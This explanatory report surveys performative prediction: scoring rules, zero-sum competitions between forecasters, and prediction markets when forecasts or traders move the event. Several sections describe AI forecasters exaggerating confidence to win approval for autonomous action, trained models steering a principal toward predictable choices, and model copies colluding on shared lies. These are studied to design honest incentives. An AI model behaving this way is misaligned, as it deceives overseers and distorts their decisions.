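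The same limits apply when the principal consults several experts, as long as no expert's report rules out what another might know. No expert may profit from the failure of the project, so the principal has to forbid short-selling. She also can't pay experts according to how much their reports change her mind, as a prediction market does. She must pay the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility, even if one changed her plans and the other confirmed them. An expert whose information turns out useless may still make money. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's payment in advance, based on what the principal would be willing to pay for that expert's information.

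The main drawback of this approach is that the principal has to write down her utility and measure it afterwards. A company can use its profit, but a government choosing between pandemic policies has no comparable number. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the principal values or whether she can report it honestly.

Forecast-invariance still matters. Boeken and colleagues note that paying the forecaster the principal's utility aligns their interests even if the forecast influences the event in other ways. But the forecast that pays best may then be false, as it was for the newspaper paid only when the bank survived.

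### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues show that the principal can sometimes get accurate probabilities as well as good recommendations. In their Theorem 4, utility runs from 0 to 1, and the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. She pays the forecaster an amount equal to her utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. The forecaster could gain at most Δ from the score by steering her to a worse action, and would lose more than Δ in expected utility.

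In the company's case the gap is 0.05, so a weight of 0.04 on accuracy is safe. The forecaster expects 0.53 from recommending the risky project and 0.49 from recommending the safe one. The accuracy payment then makes the true probabilities the single best forecast for the risky project.

The method depends on knowing the gap between the two projects' values. If the safe project were worth 0.495 instead of 0.45, the same weight of 0.04 would lead the forecaster to recommend it, because the expected payment would be 0.535, against 0.53 for the other project. This is also why Oesterheld and Conitzer found that only expected utility can be strictly rewarded. They allow any beliefs about the actions, so two actions can be so close in expected utility that even a tiny accuracy payment changes the recommendation.

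Boeken and colleagues suggest that the principal could assume a gap when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a dangerous operation or a bold marketing campaign. But she may be least sure in those cases that one option is clearly better than the other.

The accuracy incentive is also weak when the gap is small. With a weight of 0.04, a forecaster who reports a 70% chance for the risky project instead of 50% loses only 0.0016 on average, while the payment for the result varies between 0 and 1. The forecaster still has no strict incentive to be accurate about rejected actions. Removing these limits requires either more than one forecaster, as in Hudson's competitions, or repeated outcomes that let the principal estimate the error separately.

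### Forecasters who want approval

So far the forecaster has cared about the principal's decision only because it affected the score. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study forecasters who want a particular decision for its own sake. Their main example is an AI agent that proposes an action and reports its confidence that the action will succeed. The principal uses the report to decide whether to approve the agent acting on its own. The agent earns a proper score for accuracy and also values approval.

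The principal wants to approve an action only if its chance of success is above a break-even point. That point is 50% if, compared with withholding approval, she gains as much from a success as she loses from a failure. Suppose the agent is scored by the Brier rule and values approval at 0.04 in units of that score. If she approves every report of 50% or more, an agent with a 30% chance of success can report 50%. This lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, which approval just offsets. Agents with chances between 30% and 50% can therefore also win approval by reporting 50%.

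She could make approval less sensitive to the report. For example, she could approve with a probability equal to the report, so that a report of 60% gives a 60% chance of approval. Agents would then add 2 percentage points to their true figure (unless that took them past 100%), and she could subtract those points. But this rule approves actions with a 30% chance of success about a third of the time and often rejects good ones.

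Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line like this, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent. Approval has to rise sharply somewhere to separate good actions from bad ones, and a sharp rise gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. So under the principal's best rule, some reports are untrue.

The exaggeration is predictable, however, so she can set the bar to allow for it. The right bar, which they call the *reserve*, is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much accuracy as approval is worth. For the Brier score this means

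(reserve − 0.5)² = 0.04,

which gives a reserve of 70%. The table shows what happens if she approves every report of 70% or more.

| True chance of success | Cost of reporting 70% instead | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0900 | 40% | No |
| 49% | 0.0441 | 49% | No |
| 51% | 0.0361 | 70% | Yes |
| 60% | 0.0100 | 70% | Yes |
| 80% | (already above the bar) | 80% | Yes |

Agents whose true chance is below 50% would lose too much by exaggerating, so they tell the truth and the principal turns them down. Agents between 50% and 70% all report 70%, and those above 70% tell the truth. The principal therefore approves exactly the actions she would approve if she knew every true chance. But the true chance behind a report of 70% could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so anyone who needs the actual risk, such as an insurer, can't recover it.

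The reserve depends on the score but not on how common good and bad proposals are. If approval is worth 0.04 in units of the logarithmic score, the reserve is about 64%. The bar doesn't have to be a sharp cutoff. Under the Brier score, she could raise the probability of approval steadily from zero at a report of 60% to one at 70% and still approve the same actions. A more gradual rise to 70% would allow some mistakes, but the losses are tiny if the slope is only slightly too low.

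The principal needs to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth 0.09 instead of 0.04, a cutoff of 70% lets through every action with a chance above 40%. If approval is worth more than 0.25, an agent at the break-even point would gain by reporting 100%, so no cutoff separates good actions from bad ones. The logarithmic score avoids this last problem because its penalty for false certainty is unlimited.

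In the model, the principal also penalizes agents for inaccuracy whether or not she approves their proposals, so she must be able to score forecasts about actions she has rejected. If she learns only how approved actions turn out, an agent whose proposal is unlikely to succeed can report any figure below the approval threshold without an accuracy penalty. The remaining penalty for exaggerating depends on a score that the agent receives only after its proposal is approved.

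## Does competition between forecasters restore honesty?

A lone forecaster can safely misstate the chances of an action that the principal then rejects, because no outcome will ever contradict the claim. A second forecaster with the same information could contradict it, if doing so paid. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, which appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, Hudson shows how to make it pay. The principal asks two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts, takes an action, and pays each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, here called Ana and Ben, Ana's expected payment is

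S(Ana's forecast, q) − S(Ben's forecast, q),

where q is the event's true probability under the action taken. Ben's payment is the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two always add up to zero.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, credit the formula to a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak, who wanted a self-financing forecasting contest.

The part of the expected Brier score that reflects how predictable the event is, −q(1 − q), is the same for Ana and Ben, so it cancels when the principal subtracts one score from the other. Ana expects to receive Ben's squared error minus her own. If she steers the principal to an action with a more predictable result, her score and Ben's rise by the same amount. Hudson notes in reply to a reader that a forecaster can't gain by making the world harder to predict either, since that lowers every forecaster's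 score equally.

Competition alone would not restore honesty. A contest that gives a single prize to the most accurate forecaster can reward exaggeration even when nobody can influence the event, because an extreme forecast may offer the best chance of winning.

### How the honest forecaster profits from a lie

In the earlier example, action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 a 25% chance. A lone forecaster scored by the Brier rule did better by giving action 1 only 20%, which led the principal to the worse action. Now suppose Ana and Ben both know the true chances. For each action, the principal believes whichever forecast is more favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

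| Ana's forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Ben's forecasts | Action taken | Ana's expected payment | Ben's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | 2 | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only Ana understates action 1, the principal believes Ben and takes it, and Ana is penalized for her 30-point error. Ben gains 0.09 on average, because he gains 0.39 if the action succeeds and loses 0.21 if it fails. If both understate action 1, the principal takes action 2 and neither forecaster gains. But either could switch to the honest 50%, get action 1 chosen, and gain an average of 0.09 from the other's lie.

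Overstating action 2 fails for a similar reason. If both forecasters give it 60%, either can earn 0.1225 by dropping to the honest 25%. This doesn't change the principal's decision, because she still believes the other forecaster's 60%.

Hudson's Theorem 2 generalises the example to any number of actions and outcomes and any group of two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and every forecaster honestly reports the probabilities of that action's outcomes. Honesty about every action is always an equilibrium. The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment, whatever the others report, because nobody's error can be less than zero. Each forecaster can therefore secure an expected payment of at least zero by being honest, and because the payments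 add up to zero, everyone must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. If the forecasters shared a lie that changed the decision, at least one of them could expect to earn more by changing their report, as in the table.

It is important that the principal believes the more favourable forecast. If the principal believed the less favourable one, Ana and Ben could both give action 1 a 20% chance, and neither could correct the lie alone.

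Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. A lone forecaster does best by reporting the true 90% for ordinary care and a higher figure for extra care. The unit then withholds the extra care, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.09 instead of −0.16. If a rival reports 20% for extra care, the unit provides it, and a forecaster who said 95% would expect to score 0.5625 lower than the rival.

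The principal only has to rank the forecasts she receives. If she instead paid a forecaster a share of the result, she would have to put a number on her utility and measure it afterwards. Ranking is still hard when each forecast covers many outcomes. Hudson says problems start with a double-digit number of outcomes, and suggests a process like a debate, in which two sides propose ways of grouping the outcomes until finer divisions would no longer change her mind.

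### Averaging the forecasts

A principal who receives conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favourable ones. Under Theorem 3, she can instead average two forecasters' forecasts if her preferences satisfy the *independence* axiom. This axiom requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it. In the example, if Ana gives action 1 a 20% chance and Ben reports honestly, the averages are 35% and 25%, so the principal still takes action 1 and Ben still profits.

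With three forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose the true chances are 70% for action 1 and 60% for action 2, but all three forecasters say 0% and 60%. The principal takes action 2. A single dissenter can raise the average for action 1 to at most 33% and lower the average for action 2 to no less than 40%, so the principal still takes action 2 and the dissenter can't profit. Two forecasters can profit by both reporting 70% for action 1 and 0% for action 2. The averages would then be about 47% and 20%, the principal would take action 1, and each of the two would expect to earn 0.245. Hudson proves that averaging works for larger groups if forecasters can form alliances like this one, or if the principal leaves some of them out at random with a small probability.

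### Why the scores have to cancel

Hudson proves in Theorem 6 that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this kind of honesty. Roughly, if honest forecasters scored higher under one action than under another, some of them would have a reason to steer the principal towards the first. Subtracting the rivals' scores on the same result removes that difference. The published version of the theorem also permits an extra term in the score that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, since a forecaster can't affect it.

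*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a similar 2008 result by Lambert and colleagues for forecasts that don't affect the event. They studied contests in which forecasters put up equal stakes and the organiser pays out exactly the total staked. Under some further conditions, such as treating all forecasters alike, any smooth payment rule that strictly rewards honesty must be built in a specific way from a strictly proper score.

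Hudson concludes that honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build zero-sum scoring into training deliberately. That conclusion holds for symmetric scores, but a principal who can measure her utility could instead pay Ana a share of the result for recommending an action, and pay Ben a proper score for forecasting what that action will lead to. Ana wants the best action, and Ben has no say in which one the principal takes. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement because it treats the two forecasters differently. Unlike Hudson's arrangement, it works even if they have different information.

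### Forecasts for rejected actions

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the principal might take, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions she certainly won't take. Theorem 2 guarantees only observational correctness. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about rejected actions, but a small enough lie doesn't hurt them either.

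Such lies are limited because a rival can profit from a large one by getting the rejected action chosen. Suppose action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 45% chance, but both forecasters forecast 35% for action 2. Ben could raise his forecast for action 2 to just over 50%, and the principal would choose it. Ben would profit because his forecast would be off by about 5 points and Ana's by 10. In equilibrium, the forecasts for action 2 must therefore be between 40% and 50%.

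The limit is much weaker for actions that are clearly worse. If action 2 has a 25% chance, Ben has to exaggerate by 25 points to get it chosen, so under the Brier score Ana and Ben can both report anything from 0 to 50%. Under the harsher logarithmic score, they can't report less than about 8%.

Hudson also describes a decision rule that makes honesty about every action strictly best. The principal takes an action the forecasters disagree about, and chooses the best-looking action only if they agree about every action. Any disagreement leads to a test, so every false forecast is risky. Hudson doesn't recommend this rule, because it relies on every forecaster knowing the exact truth. If Ana and Ben differed by a thousandth of a percentage point about a disastrous action, the principal might have to take it.

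Partial randomisation is more practical. Chen and colleagues' method requires the principal to take every action with some probability, even a treatment that the forecaster expects to kill the patient. With zero-sum scoring, the principal can randomise only among acceptable actions. Suppose two treatments give a 50% and a 45% chance of survival, and a third is almost certainly fatal. A hospital that uses the second treatment once in a hundred cases and never uses the third gets honest forecasts for the first two, and lowers its survival rate by 0.05 percentage points. It also doesn't have to divide each score by the probability of the action taken, because an honest forecaster expects a score of zero whichever action is taken.

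According to Theorem 12, the principal then chooses each action with the same probability as she would if she knew the truth. The theorem assumes that she believes the most favourable forecast for each action. It also assumes that when she randomises, a better forecast for an action must not lead her to rule it out, a worse forecast for one action must not lead her to rule out another, and changes to the forecast of an action she has ruled out must not affect the rest. The forecasters may still misstate how bad the fatal treatment is, but not so much that she would use it.

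### Choosing among thousands of actions

The principal has to describe her actions in fine detail, as the difference between a lockdown and mild advice showed, so the list of actions can become very long. In Hudson's example, a diner has to ask about every dish at every restaurant, because a forecast for a whole restaurant could still influence which dish they order.

Theorem 7 shows that the principal doesn't have to compare every item. If there are 1,024 dishes, the diner can split them in half, ask how enjoyable the meal will be if the search continues in each half, keep the better half, and repeat until one dish is left, which takes ten comparisons. The forecasts stay honest because the forecasters can reason backwards from the last round. That round compares two single dishes, so by Theorem 2 the diner will choose the better one. An honest forecast for a pair of dishes in the round before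 is therefore the forecast for the better dish in the pair, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

A sufficiently capable forecaster can shorten the search to a single comparison. The diner first asks which dish they will end up choosing, then compares it with all the others taken together. The first forecast needs a separate, ordinary score because it isn't conditional and has no competing forecast. This saves the diner effort, but the forecasters still have to work out which of the other dishes is best.

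### Training models against each other

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the simulation described earlier, which was designed to reward a small neural network during training for influencing the principal's choice. Another network, with random settings, determined the true chances of eight outcomes from eight context variables and the action taken. The principal chose randomly among eight actions, with a higher chance of choosing those with higher expected utility.

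Hudson created the competition in two ways. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Training then improved each forecast while holding the other fixed.

When trained without intervention, the model steered the principal towards predictable actions, its accuracy across all eight actions fell, and her utility levelled off. Under both forms of competition, accuracy kept improving for the chosen actions and across all eight, and the principal's utility kept rising. These differences were statistically significant.

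In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. Competition against a frozen copy worked about as well as removing the gradient that ran through the principal's choice. This is the expected mathematical result, because the model's score and the frozen copy's score have the same influence term, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the error term.

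The dropout version reduced steering faster, reached a higher accuracy, and gave the principal more utility. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate forecaster gains from getting its action chosen, which helps training when it gets stuck. The evidence for this extra benefit is mixed. The dropout version did significantly better than removing the gradient but not significantly better than using the frozen copy, even though the latter two methods are nearly equivalent.

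The results didn't change much when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the model on historical data. But they come from one small artificial world in which the influence reached the model through its gradient. Hudson didn't test a model that had learned to search for the report with the best score.

It is also unclear how to fit the competition into the training of a large language model, which mostly uses text that the model's predictions can't affect. Hudson doubts that such text alone could teach a model how to behave when its forecasts can change outcomes, and proposes adding practice cases in which forecasts influence simple AI decision makers. Hudson acknowledges that the model might learn to avoid steering outcomes in the practice cases but still steer them elsewhere, but considers this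 a somewhat unnatural way to generalise.

### When the forecasts move the event directly

Hudson's theorems assume that forecasts affect the event only through the principal's action. A published forecast of a bank run violates this assumption because depositors read it too. A short calculation made for this report shows what competition can do in such cases.

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the event without conditions, and the principal publishes the average of their forecasts. The event's probability responds to the average with slope a around a fixed point p*. Ben reports p*, and Ana reports p* + d. The average is then d/2 above the fixed point, which moves the event's probability by ad/2. Ben's error is ad/2 and Ana's is d − ad/2, so under the Brier score Ana expects

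(ad/2)² − (d − ad/2)² = (a − 1)d².

If a is below 1, any departure from the fixed point loses money. The analyst in the earlier example, with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of 70%, did best alone by announcing 85%. Against a rival who announces 70%, announcing 85% has an expected payment of −0.016. Ana does best by being honest even if Ben isn't. If he departs from the fixed point by e, she expects (1 − a)(e² − d²), which is still largest when d = 0.

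The incentive reverses when the slope is above 1. Suppose the slope is 1.5 and the fixed point is 70%. If Ana says 80% and Ben says 70%, the average is 75% and the true chance becomes 77.5%. That is closer to Ana's exaggeration than to Ben's forecast, so she expects to gain 0.005. The newspaper's 60% forecast of a bank run had a slope of 1.225, so two competing newspapers would have a reason to abandon it.

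Whether exaggeration benefits Ana also depends on how the principal publishes the forecasts. If Ana and Ben report simultaneously and the principal publishes only Ana's forecast, the same calculation gives Ana (2a − 1)d², so exaggeration already benefits her above a slope of one half. The principal can prevent this at any slope by publishing Ana's forecast first, letting Ben respond to it, and keeping his answer secret until the outcome is known. Ben then does best by reporting f(p), the true probability after Ana's announcement, and Ana loses the square of her own error. The analyst who announces 85% would lose 0.011, and only a fixed point avoids a loss. But every fixed point gives Ana the same score, so a newspaper in her position would have no reason to choose 10% over 90%, even though the bank is more likely to survive at 10%.

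### Rivals who know different things

Competition works in Hudson's theorems because each forecaster can correct the other's mistakes. But if Ben is badly informed, Ana may gain more by letting the principal act on his mistake. Suppose Ana knows that action 1 has a 60% chance of success and action 2 has 30%, while Ben believes the chances are 50% and 55%. If both report what they believe, the principal takes action 1, and Ana expects a score of 0.01 for being more accurate than Ben. If she lowers her forecast for action 1 to 50%, the principal relies on Ben's 55% and takes action 2. Ben's forecast for that action is 25 points too high, so Ana's expected score rises to 0.0625, while the principal's chance of success falls from 60% to 30%. The last trader in the decision market for solar and wind energy had the same incentive.

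Hudson's paper does not resolve the case where the forecasters have different information. In *Avoiding Incentives for Performative Prediction in AI*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, Hudson reports having worked on this case extensively and doubts that it has a solution without further unrealistic assumptions. Hudson considers the problem less urgent if both forecasters are dropout versions of one model, since they have the same information. In the small simulation, giving the forecasters different information made no difference.

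Using two versions of one model creates another difficulty, because they may also make the same choices. Whenever Ana and Ben submit identical forecasts, both receive zero, whether the forecasts are true or false. Ben can gain 0.09 by exposing Ana's lie only if he is honest while she lies. A causal forecaster takes the rival's report as given and so has a reason to be honest. An evidential forecaster expects an identical copy to make the same choice it does, so it expects zero whether it lies or is honest. Training in Hudson's experiments held the rival's forecast fixed, so it never compared shared lies with shared honesty. A capable model that reasons about its copy might make that comparison. The principal therefore faces a trade-off, because forecasters similar enough to share all their information are also the most likely to make the same choices.

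### Forecasters who cooperate

Two forecasters can't raise their combined payment by colluding, because it is always zero. But if they want something other than the score, such as a particular decision, they can lie together without lowering that total. Their only deterrent is the temptation to betray each other and collect the 0.09.

With three or more forecasters, some can profit at the expense of the rest. Chun and Shachter prove that any coalition that leaves someone out can coordinate its reports to earn more in total, whatever happens, if its members disagree. Suppose a coalition has two members, one who believes an event has a 20% chance and another who believes 80%, and a third forecaster is outside it. If both members report 50%, their combined Brier-based payment is 0.09 higher whether or not the event happens, and the extra money comes out of the outsider's payment. The principal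 sees two matching reports and never learns how much the members disagreed. This doesn't hurt her if she uses only the average forecast and the Brier score, because the two members' average is still 50%.

The members don't have to know about the coalition. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each user what their own forecast would have earned, and submits the same compromise forecast for all of them. The portal is guaranteed a profit even if it knows nothing about the event. This profit depends on disagreement, so it disappears if the forecasters share the same beliefs, as Hudson assumes. A principal can also prevent it by using only two forecasters, since there is then no one outside the coalition to pay for the profit.

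Zero-sum scoring doesn't protect against a forecaster who can influence the event by means other than the forecast. If Ana forecasts 90%, Ben forecasts 50%, and Ana secretly makes the event happen, she scores 0.24. She gains because the outcome is closer to her forecast than to Ben's, and subtracting Ben's score doesn't cancel that advantage. Hudson accepts this but replies that, by default, a predictive model can only make predictions. That reply doesn't apply to a forecaster that also has tools, money or people to carry out its plans.

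## Do prediction markets stay honest when prices or traders move the event?

A prediction market combines many people's bets into a single public forecast. Traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is a 70% forecast. If depositors see a high price for a bank run, they may withdraw their money. A trader can also bet on an event and then make it happen, even if nobody else looks at the price. Having many small traders helps keep the market honest when only the price affects the event, but it gives little protection against traders who act to change the event themselves.

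### When the price moves the event

Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which all traders simultaneously submit one forecast each. The price is a weighted average of these forecasts, and a trader's weight w is roughly their share of the money in the market. The price determines the event's probability through the response function f. Each trader's forecast is then scored with a strictly proper scoring rule.

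Traders who raise their forecast by one point raise the price by only w points. Their influence on the event shrinks in proportion to their weight, but the penalty for a wrong forecast stays the same. In a Nash equilibrium, the distance between a trader's forecast and the event's true probability is therefore at most

w × |f′| × |G′|/G″.

This is w times the earlier limit on a lone forecaster's error. The table applies the model to the analyst's company, where 70% is the only fixed point and the strength of influence is 0.3. All traders have equal weight and earn the Brier score.

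| Number of traders | Price | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 70.09% | 70.03% |

If every trader's weight is small enough, the price, the individual forecasts and the true probability are all as close together as we like. The price is then close to a fixed point, but not necessarily a good one. In the bank-run example, a market of small traders can settle near 10%, 60% or 90%, because no single trader can move the price far enough to reach a fixed point that scores better.

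Real markets often subtract the previous forecast's score from each trader's own. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that the subtraction doesn't matter in their model. That is true if traders can't influence the event, but when they can, the subtraction changes what a trader gains from doing so, because the subtracted score also depends on the outcome. A lone trader paid for improving on an opening price of 50% would move the price to 85%, like the analyst. If the market opens at 60%, the trader does best by moving the price to 77.5%, and if it opens at 70%, by leaving the price alone.

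### One large trader

Suppose one trader has half the weight in the market and fifty others have 1% each. In equilibrium, the large trader forecasts 74.5%, the small traders forecast 70.9%, and the price is 72.7%. The true chance of success is 70.8%, so the small traders are almost exactly right, but the price is nearly two points too high.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an observer would therefore do better to read the small traders' forecasts than the price. But if everyone did so, the price would no longer move the event, and the model would no longer apply.

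The model fixes each trader's weight in advance. In a real market, small traders who noticed that the price was too high could sell more shares and push it down, as far as their money allowed. The model also has only one round of trading, assumes that all traders know the response function, and leaves out private information, which is the usual reason for running a market. It doesn't cover traders who want to move the price for other reasons, such as a political donor who buys shares in a candidate to make the candidate look strong. Oesterheld and colleagues also don't study when an equilibrium exists.

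### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proves a similar result for firms whose predictions shape what people do. Its main example is a video platform that predicts what viewers will watch and recommends videos accordingly. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change it could cause in people's behaviour by switching to a different predictive model. If the analyst announces 70% for many similar companies, switching to 0% would lower their success rate from 70% to 49%, so the analyst's power over their success is at least 0.21.

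The platform can fit its model to what viewers already do, or it can steer them towards habits that are easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy a firm gets from steering is at most four times the product of its power and the rate at which its loss changes with people's behaviour. A firm with little power therefore gains little from steering and might as well learn from its data.

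When many firms with the same objective divide the users evenly between them, each firm's power shrinks. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms collude, they combine their power and choose a performatively optimal point, as a monopoly would. Similarly, in the market for the analyst's company, ten traders acting separately produce a price of 70.9%, but they all forecast 85% if they coordinate to maximise their combined score. Counting traders therefore isn't enough to tell whether a market is safe, since one investor might control many accounts.

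Hardt and colleagues also describe a setting in which even two competing firms have no performative power, because users can switch to whichever firm treats them better. This stronger protection doesn't carry over to most public forecasts. For example, a bank's customers can ignore a market that predicts a run, but they still lose money if other customers believe it.

### Paying forecasters who could cause harm

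A trader with a small share of the money in a market can still have a large influence on the event. For example, an engineer who makes a small bet that a product won't launch on time may be able to delay the launch single-handedly. Similar fears ended a proposed US government market on political events in the Middle East in 2003. According to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019), Congress worried that terrorists would have more reason to carry out attacks if they could bet on them.

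Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the principal. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. For a yes-or-no event, the main requirement is that no forecast may leave the forecaster better off under the outcome the principal doesn't want, such as a project's failure.

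The Brier score doesn't meet this requirement, because a forecast below 50% works like a short position. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of success scores −0.04 if the project fails and −0.64 if it succeeds, so they have a reason to sabotage it. Under the p² rule, which never creates a short position, the same forecast scores −0.04 if the project fails and 0.36 if it succeeds. A strictly proper, principal-aligned rule therefore exists for any yes-or-no event if the principal knows which outcome she prefers.

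Shi and colleagues prove that the worst-case cost of an aligned scheme, relative to one that isn't aligned, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. An ordinary market avoids this increase by paying each trader only for their change to the forecast. The payments for intermediate forecasts cancel, so the principal pays only for the difference between the opening and final forecasts, however many people trade.

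But paying traders for changes to the forecast brings back the incentive for sabotage, even under the p² rule. A trader who lowers the forecast from 80% to 60% loses 0.12 if the project succeeds and gains 0.28 if it fails. The principal can realign forecasters' incentives with its own by paying each of them the full score, but this costs more. If ten forecasters correctly announce 60%, each earns 0.36 on average, for a total of 3.6. A market that opened at zero would pay an average of 0.36 in total for the same forecast.

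Costs outside the market may also deter sabotage. A trader with 100 one-dollar shares who can raise an event's chance by 20 points gains $20 on average by doing so, and won't do so if the effort costs more. Di and colleagues modelled two employees who bet on a project's success under the Brier rule and choose each week whether to work hard on it. If the difference in cost between working hard and slacking is within a suitable range, the employees report their beliefs truthfully and work exactly as they would have without the market. Within that range, employees for whom hard work costs more than slacking will slack and honestly predict the consequences. When the two cost the same, the market can change both their work and their reports.

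### Forecasting one's own actions

Sometimes the principal asks people to predict their own actions. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, consider a worker who has to photograph a location tomorrow, by day or at night. Today the worker states the probability of each option, but chooses between them only after seeing the weather. The table shows how much each choice is worth to the worker before any payment for the forecast.

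| | Sunny (70% chance) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph by day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Photograph at night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, a worker who makes their best forecast then has every reason to act with the probabilities they stated. Under any other payment rule, this fails for some workers. The analyst exaggerated because the forecast was their only way to influence the company. The worker can change the action directly and earns the most by describing their plan truthfully, whatever it is.

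However, the score can change the worker's plan. Suppose the worker is paid by the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. If the maximum payment is 5, the worker follows the best plan, which is to work at night only if it rains, and honestly forecasts a 90% chance of working by day. If the maximum payment is 10, the worker does better by announcing 100% and working by day even in the rain. Keeping the forecast true loses 8 units of value on a rainy day, or 0.8 on average, but certainty raises the expected payment by more than that, from about 9.06 to 10. Oka and colleagues prove that the average loss can't exceed the maximum payment, so a principal can limit the disruption to people's plans by paying less for their forecasts.

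Oka and colleagues tested the method in computer simulations. Finding the best plan can take a long search, so their simulated workers used a shortcut. They started with a forecast, chose the best action for each type of weather, revised the forecast to match, and repeated these steps until nothing changed. The shortcut always ends in a forecast that comes true. In random problems with four to eight possible actions, it gave workers more than 92% of the best possible result and took about two rounds on average. When something happened that the workers hadn't planned for, higher payments made them more likely to stick to an action they had listed as possible, even if another action suited them better.

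### Rigging the outcome together

People who jointly decide an outcome can also bet on it and coordinate with each other. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das model two people, Alice and Bob, who trade one after the other and then each vote 0 or 1. The market pays out according to the average vote. Students who bet on the ratings they give their own teachers are in a similar position.

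Alice and Bob each have private information about how the teacher deserves to be rated. Alice always trades, and votes for whatever earns her the most. Bob may stay out of the market, and if he does, he votes honestly.

If Bob is likely to trade, he and Alice can collude without speaking. Under the Brier score, Alice moves the price from 50% to 75% and votes 1. Bob then does best by moving the price to 100% and voting 1 too. The market maker loses the maximum amount, three quarters of it to Alice and one quarter to Bob. Alice stops at 75% because at a higher price Bob would earn more by voting 0, which would make the average vote 50%, and moving the price back to 50%.

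The final price is perfectly accurate, so anyone who judged this market by its record would trust it completely, even though the price gives no information about the teacher's quality.

If Bob is likely enough not to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote, and her price equals the average vote she expects. In many cases, observers can work out her private information from that price. But the probability that Bob doesn't trade has to be high. In one example with the Brier score, Alice thinks Bob has a 75% chance of having favourable information, and her price is informative only if the probability that he doesn't trade is above about 95%. Chakraborty and Das also add honest voters who don't trade. The price then reflects some private information even when Alice and Bob both trade, because they have to predict the other votes.

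### Earnings calls and five-minute bets

In October 2025, traders bet on which words people would say during an earnings call of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, mentioned the market and recited several of the words. This took him almost no effort and settled the bets on those words. Scoring-rule theory explains why someone with a bet would do this, but it explains Armstrong's behaviour only if he stood to gain from the bets. The incident shows that a market can influence an event by drawing the attention of the person who decides the outcome, even if that person has no bet.

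Short-term bets on bitcoin provide better evidence about traders with money at stake. The betting platform Polymarket offers a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin rises over a five-minute interval, and nothing otherwise. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford University and Singapore Management University published a study of these contracts. According to a report carried by Webull, they found that traders bet on a rise and then bought bitcoin on the exchange Binance in the closing seconds to push up the price. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports that unusual trading in bitcoin itself coincided with the settlement of the contracts.

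The bitcoin traders manipulated the event itself, so having small weights in the betting market would not have prevented it. Such manipulation is profitable when the expected gain on the bet exceeds the cost of moving the bitcoin price. This case doesn't test the prediction that many small traders keep prices near a fixed point, because the traders moved the outcome by buying bitcoin, not through the price of the bet. Testing that prediction would require a market whose own price affects the event and a way to measure how the event responds.

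The researchers blame the contract's design. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that the unusual trading largely disappeared when contracts lasted 15 minutes instead of five. This is probably because bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price in 15 minutes, so a small push at the end is less likely to change the result. The researchers also propose settling contracts on an average price over time, which would force a manipulator to hold the price up for longer. Both changes make the outcome more expensive to move, but neither would help with a bet on whether an executive says a particular word, because the executive only has to say it once.

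## Can a forecaster be paid so that influence earns nothing?

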